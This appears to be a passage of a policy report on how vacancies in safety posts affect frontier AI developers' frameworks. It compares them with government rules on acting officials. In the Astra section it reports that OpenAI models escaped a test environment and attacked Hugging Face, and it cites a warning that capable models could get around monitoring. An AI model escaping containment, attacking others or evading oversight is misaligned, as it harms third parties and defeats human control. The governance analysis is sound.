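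Agarwal did part of the job in the meantime. By mid-April she had led the SAG for about two months, and her time in charge overlapped with Candela's by more than a month. OpenAI described her as deciding which protections a model needed. This looks like a prepared handover of the advisory work. The rest of the work, such as planning next year's tests and arguing for staff to run them, went to teams with narrower tasks, and it is less clear who did it for the company as a whole.

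OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report about three weeks after Candela left, and GPT-5 followed in August 2025. The Financial Times had reported in April that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that its practices were still "really rigorous". The dates are only weak evidence that the vacancy caused the missing report or the shorter tests. In February, while Candela still had the job, OpenAI had released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing its safety report. Competition between companies explains the missing GPT-4.1 report and the shorter tests at least as well as the vacancy does.

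The vacancy may have mattered more for the framework itself. OpenAI published the 2025 version about three weeks after Candela moved. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said he was happy overall to see an update, but criticised OpenAI for quietly dropping a promise to test models that it had specially trained for risky fields. A head of preparedness would have been a natural defender of that promise. But OpenAI said Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new text, so he may have agreed to the change before he left.

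Another former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so closed off inside OpenAI that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. That makes a vacancy hard to spot, since staff who could have asked why the post was empty may not have known what its holder was supposed to do.

### An interim head of safety during the Astra decisions

OpenAI handled its next vacancy much faster, and already had a replacement when Heidecke's departure became public in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Amelia (Mia) Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Stan reported that Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor. The search suggests that OpenAI had not abolished Heidecke's post when it gave Glaese her wider one.

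On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson called her "our head of safety", without the word "interim". OpenAI may have given her the job permanently, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title. "Head of safety" also differs slightly from "head of safety systems". It is unclear whether the company had formally ended its search.

Her interim status makes no difference under the Preparedness Framework, because an interim head has the same advisory role as a permanent one. But like the deputy in the invented case, she may have found it harder to object if she wanted the permanent job. OpenAI did not announce a limit on her time as interim head, although governments often set one for acting officials.

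OpenAI faced some of its hardest safety decisions to date in those weeks. In July its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

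In August the company also paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns, and noted that the framework had committed the company to a pause at the Critical level. The pause suggests that safety decisions need not be weak under an interim head, but it is only modest evidence because an attack on another company would have pressured any management to slow down.

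Jain's part in these decisions is unclear. OpenAI's August statement uses "we" throughout and does not name the SAG or any officer. Glaese explained the pause to the press. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that staff could not continue with their work until the training runs met the new requirements, "as long as it takes". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, also spoke. Glaese's presence might mean that she made the decision, or only that OpenAI preferred to send a more senior person to the briefing. Jain's role in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model whose planned October release the company dropped in September, is also unclear.

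In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, because it had not yet specified what safeguards such a model would need. In the Astra case, it described many new protections in an August 2026 statement, not in a new version of the framework. Somebody had to judge that these were enough to continue. Under the April 2025 rules, Altman or someone he had chosen would have made that decision, with advice from the SAG.

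One rule in the August statement works even when a safety post is vacant. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. If one team has no head, the other two still get the alert, and nobody needs permission to stop. OpenAI has no similar rule for releases, where a missing adviser makes it easier to continue.

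### Should the same executive run safety and research?

According to the disputed Financial Times report, OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July to streamline the company before it sold shares to the public. In its denial to The Next Web, OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

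OpenAI's three subjects are the three kinds of ability that the Preparedness Framework tracks most closely, which supports the company's claim that the work continued. Dividing the work by subject also makes the company less vulnerable to a resignation. The departure of a single head of preparedness had affected all three areas, but losing the expert on biological risks would leave the other two intact.

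Critics worry about dangers that span subjects. The Next Web objected that no single team now had the whole picture, and the framework supports this concern. In it, OpenAI warns that a model with both strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get around the company's monitoring, making every other risk harder to control. The attack on Hugging Face had just shown that this was a practical problem. In theory Jain would bring the three subjects together, so it matters more whether she had the time and standing to do so as interim head.

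The wider merger, under Glaese, has a stronger case than its critics usually allow. OpenAI argues that powerful models can be dangerous during training, before anyone has decided to release them. A safety executive with no authority over research would have to persuade someone else to stop a training run, whereas Glaese could presumably stop one herself. The new monitoring also uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks, by the company's estimate, and that power is easier to get from research if the same person runs both safety and research.

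Separate safety teams had not always done well at OpenAI. The company disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than humans, after both of the team's leaders left in May 2024. Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power it had been promised. Being separate from the rest of research may have kept the team's views independent, but it did not give the team the resources it needed.

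Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, drew a different lesson when he left, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If he was right, a research executive who also runs safety will feel the same pressure to deliver new models, and will have nobody of equal rank to argue with. Putting safety under a research leader evidently did not settle the matter the first time, since, as Stan points out, the July merger was OpenAI's second such move in less than two years.

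Even if the merger improves the daily work, it makes it harder to find an independent stand-in when the head of safety leaves. Glaese is the obvious person to cover, because the post reports to her, but she would then be advising on models that her own researchers had built. A separate safety organisation would have other senior people to choose from. OpenAI could avoid the problem by naming a deputy from within the safety teams in advance, and its quick choice of Jain suggests that it had someone suitable.

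### November 2023: when the chief executive was missing

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. By Monday it had replaced her with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back. Late on 21 November the company announced a deal for him to return, with a largely new board.

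The episode did not test the Preparedness Framework, which did not exist yet. OpenAI published the beta version only a month after the dismissal, yet it made the chief executive the final decision-maker and included no rule for an interim chief executive. The 2025 version has no such rule either.

If those rules had been in force, Murati and then Shear would presumably have counted as "the CEO", because the board had appointed them. Either could have approved a dangerous model, or replaced the whole SAG, within hours of being appointed. Murati knew OpenAI's models well, but Shear came from outside and had said publicly that he favoured slowing AI development. He would have needed the SAG's advice more than OpenAI's other chief executives, but he would have been just as free to ignore it.

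The chief executive's power to designate someone else works for a holiday or an illness, when the chief executive still has the job, but it is less helpful after a dismissal. Suppose Altman had named a colleague in October to make the final decisions on releases. The framework does not specify whether the colleague would have kept that power once Altman was dismissed. If so, the board would have removed Altman but left his chosen decision-maker in place. If not, nobody could have approved a release until the board appointed a new chief executive. The second reading seems better, since a designated person acts for the chief executive and should not keep the power after the chief executive leaves.

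In November 2023 OpenAI was without a chief executive for almost no time, because the board named Murati interim chief executive in the same announcement that removed Altman. The more serious weakness was that OpenAI relies on its directors to correct a chief executive's bad decision, and most of them were about to lose their seats in the same dispute. An interim chief executive could have approved a release on the Monday, and by Wednesday that person and most of the directors entitled to reverse the decision would have been leaving their posts.

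OpenAI could reduce this risk with a short addition to the framework requiring a written SAG recommendation before an interim chief executive approves any model above the danger thresholds. The interim chief executive could still pause training or withdraw a model at once. The SAG's members would have to keep their seats during the change, or the new chief executive could replace them with people who agreed.

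## Other developers' frameworks and the laws that govern them

Anthropic and OpenAI both state who has the final say on a release, but other large developers are less clear. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, names two officers. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) refers to executives and their delegates. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the decision to an unnamed internal body, and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* gives it to "senior leadership". xAI (2026) sets conditions for a release but doesn't name anyone to judge whether a model meets them.

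| Developer | Who decides on a release | Person, office or committee | Delegates, deputies, absence or vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" | Two named offices | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | "Executive Officers (or their delegates)" | Several executives, not named | Delegates for release decisions; absence and vacancy not mentioned |
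| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "the appropriate governance function" | An unnamed body, possibly a committee | Not mentioned |
| Amazon, 2025 | "Amazon's senior leadership" | A group of executives, not named | Not mentioned in the governance rules |
| xAI, June 2026 | Risks must be "determined to be acceptable" | Nobody named in the release rules | No stand-ins in the release or incident rules |

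### Meta's two officers

Meta first named the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as decision-makers in the 2026 version of its framework. The same revision changed the rule for a model at the critical level, the highest level of danger, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", which lets work continue if the company judges that it has reduced the risk enough. The 2025 rule required little judgment from an officer, but somebody now has to decide whether safeguards are good enough, so a vacancy matters more than it would have in 2025.

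On a strict reading, Meta cannot release a model while the Director's post is empty, because nobody can assign the model a risk level. The Chief AI Officer "and" the Director assign that level after staff have tested the model without its safeguards, and it determines the security measures Meta needs before it can consider a release. The release decision itself apparently needs only one of them, since the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director may approve it.

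A second opinion is also most useful in setting the risk level, because an optimistic early rating can remove most of the later checks. If the Chief AI Officer alone rates a model "moderate or lower", Meta considers it safe for broad release without specific safeguards against the catastrophes in its framework. A "high" rating would require safeguards that reduce the risk, and evidence that they work.

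A vacancy in the Chief AI Officer post causes a different problem, because two parts of Meta's text conflict. One lets the Director approve a release, while the other requires "the approval of the Chief AI Officer". Meta may intend the Director to handle minor releases, but it does not say so. The cautious course would be to appoint an interim Chief AI Officer before any major release. Otherwise, the Director would be working without the executive who supervises the role and is responsible for providing the staff, money and computing power for the tests.

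Both officers must also confirm any update to the framework. Meta promises an update at least every twelve months, and the next is due by 7 April 2027. If either post is vacant then, Meta will have to publish late or without one of the confirmations, much as Anthropic would without its safety officer.

A vacancy should disrupt reports of violations less, because Meta is developing a procedure that sends every report to both officers and an internal governance team. If one officer leaves, the other officer and the team will still receive the reports.

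One of Meta's rules still applies when an oversight post is vacant. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and does not release it in the planned form until harder tests are complete. Meta could extend this rule to cover a vacant Director post by treating every new model as high risk until two people have agreed on a lower rating.

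### Microsoft's delegates

Microsoft is the only one of the five companies whose release rules clearly allow for a stand-in. Staff send the executives responsible for AI governance a recommendation, in which they must argue that the safeguards have brought the model down to low or medium risk and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives "(or their delegates)" make the final decision. They must also assess whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find out everything the model can do.

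Microsoft's wording works well when an executive is on holiday. As with OpenAI's rule, however, it is unclear whether a delegate keeps the power after the executive resigns. Microsoft is better protected than OpenAI because its framework refers to several executives. The others could presumably decide or appoint a new delegate, although the framework does not specify how many must agree.

Microsoft also places no limits on who can be a delegate, so an executive could choose someone from the team that built the model. Elsewhere in the same document, the company requires the staff who decide whether to bring in outside evaluators to be independent of the development team, and it could extend that requirement to delegates by adding one sentence.

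Even when every post is filled, delegation lets an executive pass an awkward decision to someone junior. A fallback rule that applied only during an absence or vacancy would avoid this problem.

Microsoft's framework names no delegate for the Chief Responsible AI Officer, who reviews changes to the company's practices before it adopts them. Because the officer reviews changes but does not approve them, managers might feel free to go ahead while the post is vacant. Microsoft promises to publish important revisions within 30 days of adopting them, so outsiders would see the new rules but would not necessarily learn that nobody had reviewed them.

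### When the decision-maker has no name

Google DeepMind sets a strict condition for release but identifies the decision-maker only vaguely. If a model has reached one of the company's danger levels, the company can release it externally "only after" the appropriate governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. For models that could speed up AI research or evade human control, the same condition covers high-risk uses inside Google. This is in effect a hold rule, because if the governance function is a committee and it cannot meet, the release has to wait.

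Google also decides which function is appropriate, which weakens the hold. If one committee has lost its chair, the company can send the decision to another. This may do no harm if the second committee knows the subject and is equally willing to refuse, but outsiders could not tell that the switch had happened. The February 2025 version of the framework named some of the bodies involved, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, but the current version names none.

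Google DeepMind added a governance section to its Frontier Safety Framework in 2026. The section describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but doesn't list them. A review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the section "thin", but judged that the update improved the framework overall. The criticism is fair about vacancies, because people outside Google can't check whether a post is filled if they don't know it exists. Google may well have detailed internal rules on deputies and quorums. If so, it could publish them with little difficulty.

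A committee that can still meet after a resignation may have lost all its knowledge of a subject. If its only biologist leaves shortly before it considers a model with worrying biology results, the remaining members can still vote, but they are less likely to notice a weak argument.

Amazon's "senior leadership" reviews the safeguards and takes part in the "go/no-go decision". This role can hardly be vacant, because a company always has some senior leaders. But when a model crosses one of Amazon's danger thresholds, the testers report this to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. If the Chief Security Officer's post is empty, the warning goes only to the lawyers and the senior vice-president whose team built the model. Nobody from security is then among the first to hear about the problem, and the release can still go ahead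 on time.

xAI divides the work by risk. It designates "risk owners", whose responsibilities include reducing the risks it has identified and watching for critical incidents. If the owner of the hacking risk resigns on a Friday and an automated alarm goes off on Saturday, somebody has to know that the alarm is now theirs to answer. xAI may temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would make harm much more likely. But the rule begins with "if we determine", and on that Saturday it may not be obvious who "we" are.

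Under a vague rule that names only "senior leadership", a company can still act after one resignation, and it can give the decision to whoever is best qualified at the time. But a vacancy can also weaken the review without breaking any published promise. This matters more now that some governments can penalise developers for breaking those promises.

### California: a fine for breaking your own framework

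California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry out the rest of the framework.

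The law leaves the design of those practices to the developers. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than a 2024 bill that the governor had vetoed. The duties above do not require a safety officer, so an empty post does not breach them by itself. A vacancy becomes a problem if it stops the developer from keeping a promise it has published.

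How soon a vacancy breaches a developer's framework depends on what the framework promises. Anthropic promises to maintain the position of its safety officer. A regulator would probably accept a few weeks of recruitment, but would have a better case after six months with no stand-in. Meta promises that the Chief AI Officer will approve deployments, so it would arguably break its framework if somebody else approved one on the first day of a vacancy. Amazon promises that its senior leadership will make the decision, which could still be true after it lost several executives.

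SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to be vague, even though it is a transparency law. The state could respond that a framework as general as Google DeepMind's does not really describe the company's governance practices, but how much detail a court would require is unclear. A developer can also protect itself without being vague by naming both the officer and a stand-in, so that a release the stand-in approves would comply with the framework.

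Suppose the invented developer's chief executive releases the model alone on 11 June, after the safety officer has resigned. California's attorney general could argue that the company failed to follow its own rule on joint approval. The company would reply that, on the loose reading of that rule, the chief executive's consent is enough. If the state won, the penalty would depend on how serious the violation was, up to $1 million.

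A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales for a developer with $500 million in revenue. A chief executive who expects to lose more than this by launching after a competitor might decide to accept the fine. Several releases during one vacancy might count as several violations, but even ten fines of $1 million would be small for Microsoft or Meta. The publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

A company's claims about its own conduct could be riskier than the vacancy itself. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. xAI (2025) wrote in the December 2025 version of its framework that the document complied with the Act. Lawyers can check such a claim before publication because it is about a text. But an announcement that a new model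 passed the company's "usual safety review" could be misleading if the usual reviewer had left a month earlier.

A company could also try to remove the problem by deleting the post from its framework. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. But at Meta and Anthropic, a change made without that officer would itself depart from the published procedure. Microsoft would have a milder version of this problem if it had no Chief Responsible AI Officer.

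Whether a vacancy breaks the law also depends on which document the law covers. At OpenAI, a vacancy that disrupts the Preparedness Framework might not be a violation, because the company has a separate, newer framework for the new laws. The state could argue that the newer framework relies on the Preparedness Framework for release decisions.

SB 53 is the most directly helpful law for reports of violations. It requires large developers to offer employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns about catastrophic risk, give the person who used it a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. If the person who handles these reports has left, the employee should notice within about a month that no update has come, and the directors should notice by the end of the quarter.

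A fine does not undo a release, so the model stays available. By contrast, some laws on acting government officials can cancel a decision that the wrong person made. The duties described here also set no deadline for filling an empty post, so a developer whose framework has no deadline has mainly its own reasons to fill the post quickly.

### The European Union: who is allowed to stand in

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risks serious enough to affect the public across the EU. Developers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. xAI takes much of its framework's terminology from the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, so the Act's general duties matter most for its two officers.

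Companies that sign the code commit to allocating four kinds of responsibility. They can do this in whatever way suits their structure, but those that follow a particular arrangement are presumed to have met the commitment.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the code's arrangement | A stand-in who would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee or another independent body | The full board |
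| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products | Another research or product executive |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | A deputy from the risk team |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar | A senior auditor |

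The stand-ins in the last column are suggestions that fit the arrangement, since the code does not name any.

Whether a vacancy breaches this commitment depends on what it means to allocate a responsibility. The better reading is that somebody has to be doing the work, because the commitment also requires companies to give the people responsible enough staff, information and computing power, which they cannot do if nobody is there. A company could argue that it has allocated monitoring to the chief risk officer's post, which still exists while it is empty, but this is hard to reconcile with the requirement to provide resources. If somebody has to be doing the work, a two-week gap covered by a capable deputy would be fine, but a six-month gap with no cover would probably not be.

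The code's arrangement has a more definite effect on the choice of stand-in. If the chief risk officer leaves and the head of research takes over the monitoring, the same person produces the risk and checks it, so the company loses the presumption that it has met the commitment. The same seems to be true if the work passes to the chief executive, who is also ultimately in charge of research and products. Losing the presumption does not prove a breach, and the company can still argue that its arrangement is good enough, but it would start from a weaker position.

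OpenAI could run into this problem if its head of safety left and the vice-president who runs both research and safety took over, depending on which post holds the monitoring role under the code. Ownership roles are easier to cover because the code expects the executives who build the models to hold them. A chief executive could take over from a missing head of research, for example, without the same problem.

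A more ambitious argument that developers need a fallback rule relies on the code's requirement for a "state-of-the-art" framework. In a sample framework that traces each part to its legal source, METR (2025) notes that this means going beyond best practice. If other safety-critical industries plan for a missing safety officer, an AI framework without such a plan looks out of date. But the argument is hard to support from AI developers' practice, because even Microsoft's delegates cover only part of the problem. A regulator would therefore have to be willing to take its standard from outside the industry.

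The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission would be unlikely to recall a model just because a signature was missing. If a deputy had examined the model carefully and approved it, a recall would protect nobody. But if the company released a model with a dangerous test result that no qualified person had reviewed, the empty post would help explain why its risk assessment was inadequate. The commitment on responsibilities does not set a deadline for replacing an officer, so the Commission would have to judge whether a gap had lasted too long.

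### New York and Illinois: a duty to name somebody?

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for complying with their safety protocols. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

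A duty to designate someone differs from a duty to follow a published framework. Under the 2025 wording, a developer whose only designated person had resigned would arguably have been breaking the statute, even if its framework was vague about that post or promised nothing about it. Under a rule like California's, whether the developer is in breach depends on what it chose to promise. Companies preparing for 2027 therefore need to check which kind of duty the amended Act and Illinois' SB 315 each impose.

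A deadline for filling the post, or a rule that cancelled decisions made while it was vacant, would change a company's behaviour more than a slightly larger fine. With a deadline of 60 days, the company would have to start recruiting at once or keep a successor ready. If a release could later be cancelled, the company's customers would want to know who had approved it before they built products on the model.

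A large developer will probably want one rule on vacancies for all these places. Microsoft already screens every model covered by the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York for early signs of dangerous abilities. It could also use a single stand-in, if it named that person in its framework and chose someone who does not run research or products. California could then hold the company to its choice, and the EU would have less reason to question the stand-in's independence.

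## Acting officials in government: who steps in, for how long, and which decisions stand

Unlike the AI laws of California and the European Union, the US government's rules for senior officials limit how long a stand-in may serve and cancel some decisions made by someone without the authority to make them. The president must nominate, and the Senate approve, officials for more than 1,200 federal posts, according to *Acting Officials Under the Vacancies Act*, a short guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies how agencies work. Approval can take many months, so Congress passed the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 (the Vacancies Act) to settle who runs an office until then.

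The Act is a fallback rule with a time limit. A deputy or another qualified official takes over for some months, then the most important powers pass to the head of the agency. Administrations of both parties have tested the Act's limits, and most of their methods would work just as well in a company.

### Who becomes the acting officer

The Act applies when an officer dies, resigns or is "otherwise unable" to do the job. Under the U.S. Code, an officer whose fixed term has ended also counts as unable. It is less clear whether the Act applies when the president fires someone. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026), a legal overview for members of Congress, reports that some lawyers think it does not, though the wording looks broad enough to cover a dismissal. If the Act does cover dismissals, a president can fire an officer and then choose the temporary replacement.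 A chief executive could do the same with a safety officer, so a company's fallback rule should state whether it covers dismissals.

The top deputy, called the "first assistant", takes over automatically unless the president chooses someone else. The president can choose someone whom the Senate has confirmed for a different post, or a senior employee of the same agency. That employee must have worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy and must earn at least as much as the top grade of the ordinary civil-service pay scale. Only the president, not the agency head, can make this choice.

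These conditions limit the choice to people whom the Senate has already examined or who know the agency. An AI company could adapt the 90-day rule by requiring a stand-in to have worked on safety recently. It should also name a single deputy. A court found that none of the National Park Service's deputy directors automatically took over from the director, because there were several and the law refers to "the" first assistant.

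The president's nominee for the permanent job usually cannot do it on an acting basis. The law makes exceptions for a first assistant who had held that position for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy, and for a first assistant whom the Senate confirmed to that position. The bar protects the Senate, because otherwise a president could put a nominee to work at once and stop pressing for a vote. In a company, a similar bar would help with the deputy who hesitates to delay a release because she wants the permanent job. But it would also disqualify the person who knows the work best, which is presumably why Congress made an exception for established deputies.

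### How long an acting officer may serve

The basic limit on acting service is 210 days, starting on the day the vacancy occurs. If an officer resigns on 1 March, that is day 1, and day 210 is 26 September. The limit applies to the vacancy as a whole, so replacing the acting officer in June does not add time. Several events can move the last day.

| What happens after the resignation on 1 March | Last day of acting service |
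|---|---|
| The president nominates nobody | 26 September |
| The president nominates nobody, but is a new president who took office that January | 25 December |
| The president nominates someone on 1 August, and the Senate returns the nomination on 15 December | 13 July of the next year |
| The president then makes a second nomination on 1 July and withdraws it on 1 October | Late April of the year after that |

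New presidents get extra time because they have so many posts to fill at once. If a post is vacant on inauguration day, or falls vacant in the 60-day period that starts then, the 210 days begin 90 days later than usual. The deadline also moves if the Senate is not in session on the last day. No limit applies when the vacancy is due to sickness.

An acting officer can serve for as long as a nomination is before the Senate. If a first or second nomination fails, an acting officer can serve for another 210 days. A third nomination adds no time. The federal appeals courts that have considered the question agree that a nomination allows acting service to resume even if the original 210 days have run out. In the example, a president who waited until 1 December to nominate someone would have no acting officer from 27 September until then, but could have one again once the nomination was made.

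An acting officer can lawfully hold a post for more than two years under a "210-day" limit. The limit still puts pressure on the president to nominate somebody, but not on the Senate to decide. An AI company could set a similar deadline for the chief executive to propose a new safety officer to the board. It would also need a deadline for the board to decide, or a stand-in could stay for years.

Many posts also have their own succession rules. A Senate committee listed about forty such rules in 1998, and they tend not to set a time limit. Julie Su, the deputy secretary of labor, ran her department for more than 210 days because a separate statute lets the deputy act "until a successor is appointed". Trial courts upheld this arrangement.

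Two fallback rules for the same post can also conflict. When the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau left, the deputy director claimed the job under the bureau's own statute, under which the deputy "shall" act. The president chose someone else under the Vacancies Act. In 2018 a trial court sided with the president, reasoning that both rules were available and he could choose between them. A developer with two safety frameworks could face the same argument if each named a different stand-in, and the chief executive would be the person most likely to choose.

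### Telling outsiders that a post is empty

Agency heads must report a vacancy immediately to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who runs the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. They must also report the name of any acting official, the date that person started, and what happens to any nomination. The GAO publishes this information in a database. Nothing comparable exists for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose name outsiders cannot easily find out, or for OpenAI's head of preparedness during the nine-month gap in that post in 2025.

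Reporting can be effective even without a penalty. In March 2018 the Comptroller General reported that Nancy Berryhill, the acting head of the Social Security Administration, had served past the time limit for acting officials. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the vacancy the next day, and she reportedly stepped down as acting commissioner soon after.

But she stayed at the agency. By April she was signing documents as a deputy commissioner "performing the duties and functions not reserved to the Commissioner", and presumably still doing much of the same work. The reports also depend on agencies sending them, and in 2019 the GAO suggested that not all agencies were fully complying.

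### When only the agency head may decide

Section 3348 of the Act applies when an office has no lawful acting officer, either because the time limit has run out or because the wrong person took over. During that time, the office's exclusive duties revert to the head of the agency, and only the head may perform them. The U.S. Code defines exclusive duties as those that a statute or regulation requires the officer "(and only that officer)" to perform.

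If anyone else performs an exclusive duty, the decision has "no force or effect". It also "may not be ratified", so an authorised person cannot make it valid by approving it later.

Suppose a regulation allows only an assistant secretary to grant mining permits. The assistant secretary resigns on 1 March, the deputy fills in as acting assistant secretary until 26 September, and no one is nominated. On 10 October the deputy grants a permit. The permit is void from the start, and the department's secretary cannot make it valid by endorsing the deputy's decision. She can, however, review the application herself and make a new decision. In a case about the National Park Service, a trial court accepted a new decision that reached much the same conclusion as an invalid one, because the agency had reconsidered the matter.

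The ban on ratification makes the time limit effective. Without it, an agency could let anybody sign decisions, then have the right person approve them in bulk if someone sued. An AI company could apply the same principle to releases that a chief executive approved alone during a vacancy. The next safety officer would have to re-examine the evidence, with the power to withdraw the model, instead of just countersigning the earlier approval.

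Congress also anticipated that agencies would rewrite their regulations. If a regulation made a duty exclusive at any time in the 180 days before the vacancy, the duty remains exclusive even if the agency later changes the regulation. California's AI law has a weaker safeguard. It lets a developer amend its framework as long as the developer publishes the change and a justification.

Reversion has limits even in the Vacancies Act. If the agency head's own post is empty and nobody is lawfully acting in it, the exclusive duties wait, as under a hold rule, and do not pass to anyone above. Congress also exempted some officials from reversion: inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside their own agencies, chief financial officers, and the general counsels of two labour agencies. The Senate committee that considered an earlier version of the bill wanted at least some of these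 officials to remain independent of the people they might investigate. An agency head who took over an inspector general's duties could end up in charge of an investigation into his or her own conduct.

A safety officer who can refuse a chief executive is more like an inspector general than an assistant secretary. Congress exempted inspectors general and similar posts from all of section 3348, including the part that voids decisions. As an odd side effect, an unlawful stand-in's decisions are not automatically void in the posts where independence matters most. Congress could have barred the agency head from taking over the duties of these posts and still voided the stand-in's decisions.

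### What counts as an exclusive duty

The scheme depends on how many duties are exclusive, and the courts disagree about that. For example, one statute might provide that "the director shall approve research grants", while another allows the head of the agency to delegate any function to any employee, as many agencies' laws do.

On the broad reading, approving grants is exclusive to the director because the statute assigns the job to the director and names no one else. The narrow reading treats it as non-exclusive because it could be delegated, whether or not anyone has delegated it. Under that reading, an official with no right to act as director could keep approving grants after the 210 days end, and section 3348 would not void the approvals.

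The narrow reading has had more success in the appeals courts, and both the executive branch and the GAO seem to accept it. In *Arthrex v. Smith & Nephew* (2022), the Federal Circuit upheld a decision by an official who was filling in while the patent office had no director. The judges reasoned that the director could have delegated this kind of decision. They acknowledged that this reading gave the Act a "vanishingly small" scope, but thought the text required it.

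A practical argument also supports this view. Most offices have hundreds of routine duties. If all of them passed to a cabinet secretary, the work would stop or the secretary would sign papers without reading them. The Justice Department argued in 1999 that the business of government "could be seriously impaired".

However, Congress provided in section 3347 that a general power to delegate does not override the Act. Senators complained in 1998 that the Justice Department was using such powers to keep people in office without a vote, and they wanted to stop it. They seem unlikely to have meant to allow the same practice as long as the official avoided the word "acting". Agencies have used delegation widely enough that ACUS (2019) covered it as a substitute for acting officials.

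A more sensible position between the two readings is that an agency may hand particular tasks to particular people, but may not give one person the entire job under another name. Several courts have moved towards this position, as the cases about federal prosecutors show. But the line is hard to draw, because an agency can hold back one minor duty and delegate everything else.

The disagreement would matter a great deal for Anthropic's policy. Under the broad reading, making judgement calls about what the policy means would be an exclusive duty of the Responsible Scaling Officer. It would not be exclusive under the narrow reading, because the policy does not forbid the officer to delegate those calls. Some federal statutes avoid the problem by stating that a power "may not be delegated". A company that wants only its safety officer to make a decision could use the same words, provided it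 also names a stand-in.

Wording elsewhere in a rule can have a similar effect. At the Interior Department, a regulation let either an assistant secretary or a deputy decide certain appeals, but only the assistant secretary's decision was final. A deputy issued a "final" decision about land for a Native American tribe after his 210 days as acting assistant secretary had expired. In 2019 a trial court held that he could not do so, because the regulation reserved final decisions for the assistant secretary.

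A delegation is valid only if the person making it holds the power at the time, so an officer who has already left cannot appoint a stand-in. On the broad reading of the Act, a reassignment of duties by regulation stands if the agency made it more than 180 days before the vacancy, but not if the agency hurried it through afterwards. This is a good reason to name a safety officer's deputy while the officer is still in post.

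### Improvised stand-ins and what the courts did about them

The leading Supreme Court case, *NLRB v. SW General* (2017), concerned an acting official who had been nominated for the permanent post. President Obama made Lafe Solomon, a senior employee of the National Labor Relations Board, its acting general counsel in 2010. He nominated Solomon the following January but kept him in the acting role. An ambulance company that the board had accused of an unfair labour practice argued that Solomon could not stay in that role once nominated.

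The government replied that the bar on nominees applied only to first assistants. The court disagreed and applied the bar to every kind of acting officer, so the board's order against the ambulance company did not stand. But because the general counsel's post is one of the exempt posts, the justices left open what should happen to decisions made by an unlawful acting officer in those posts.

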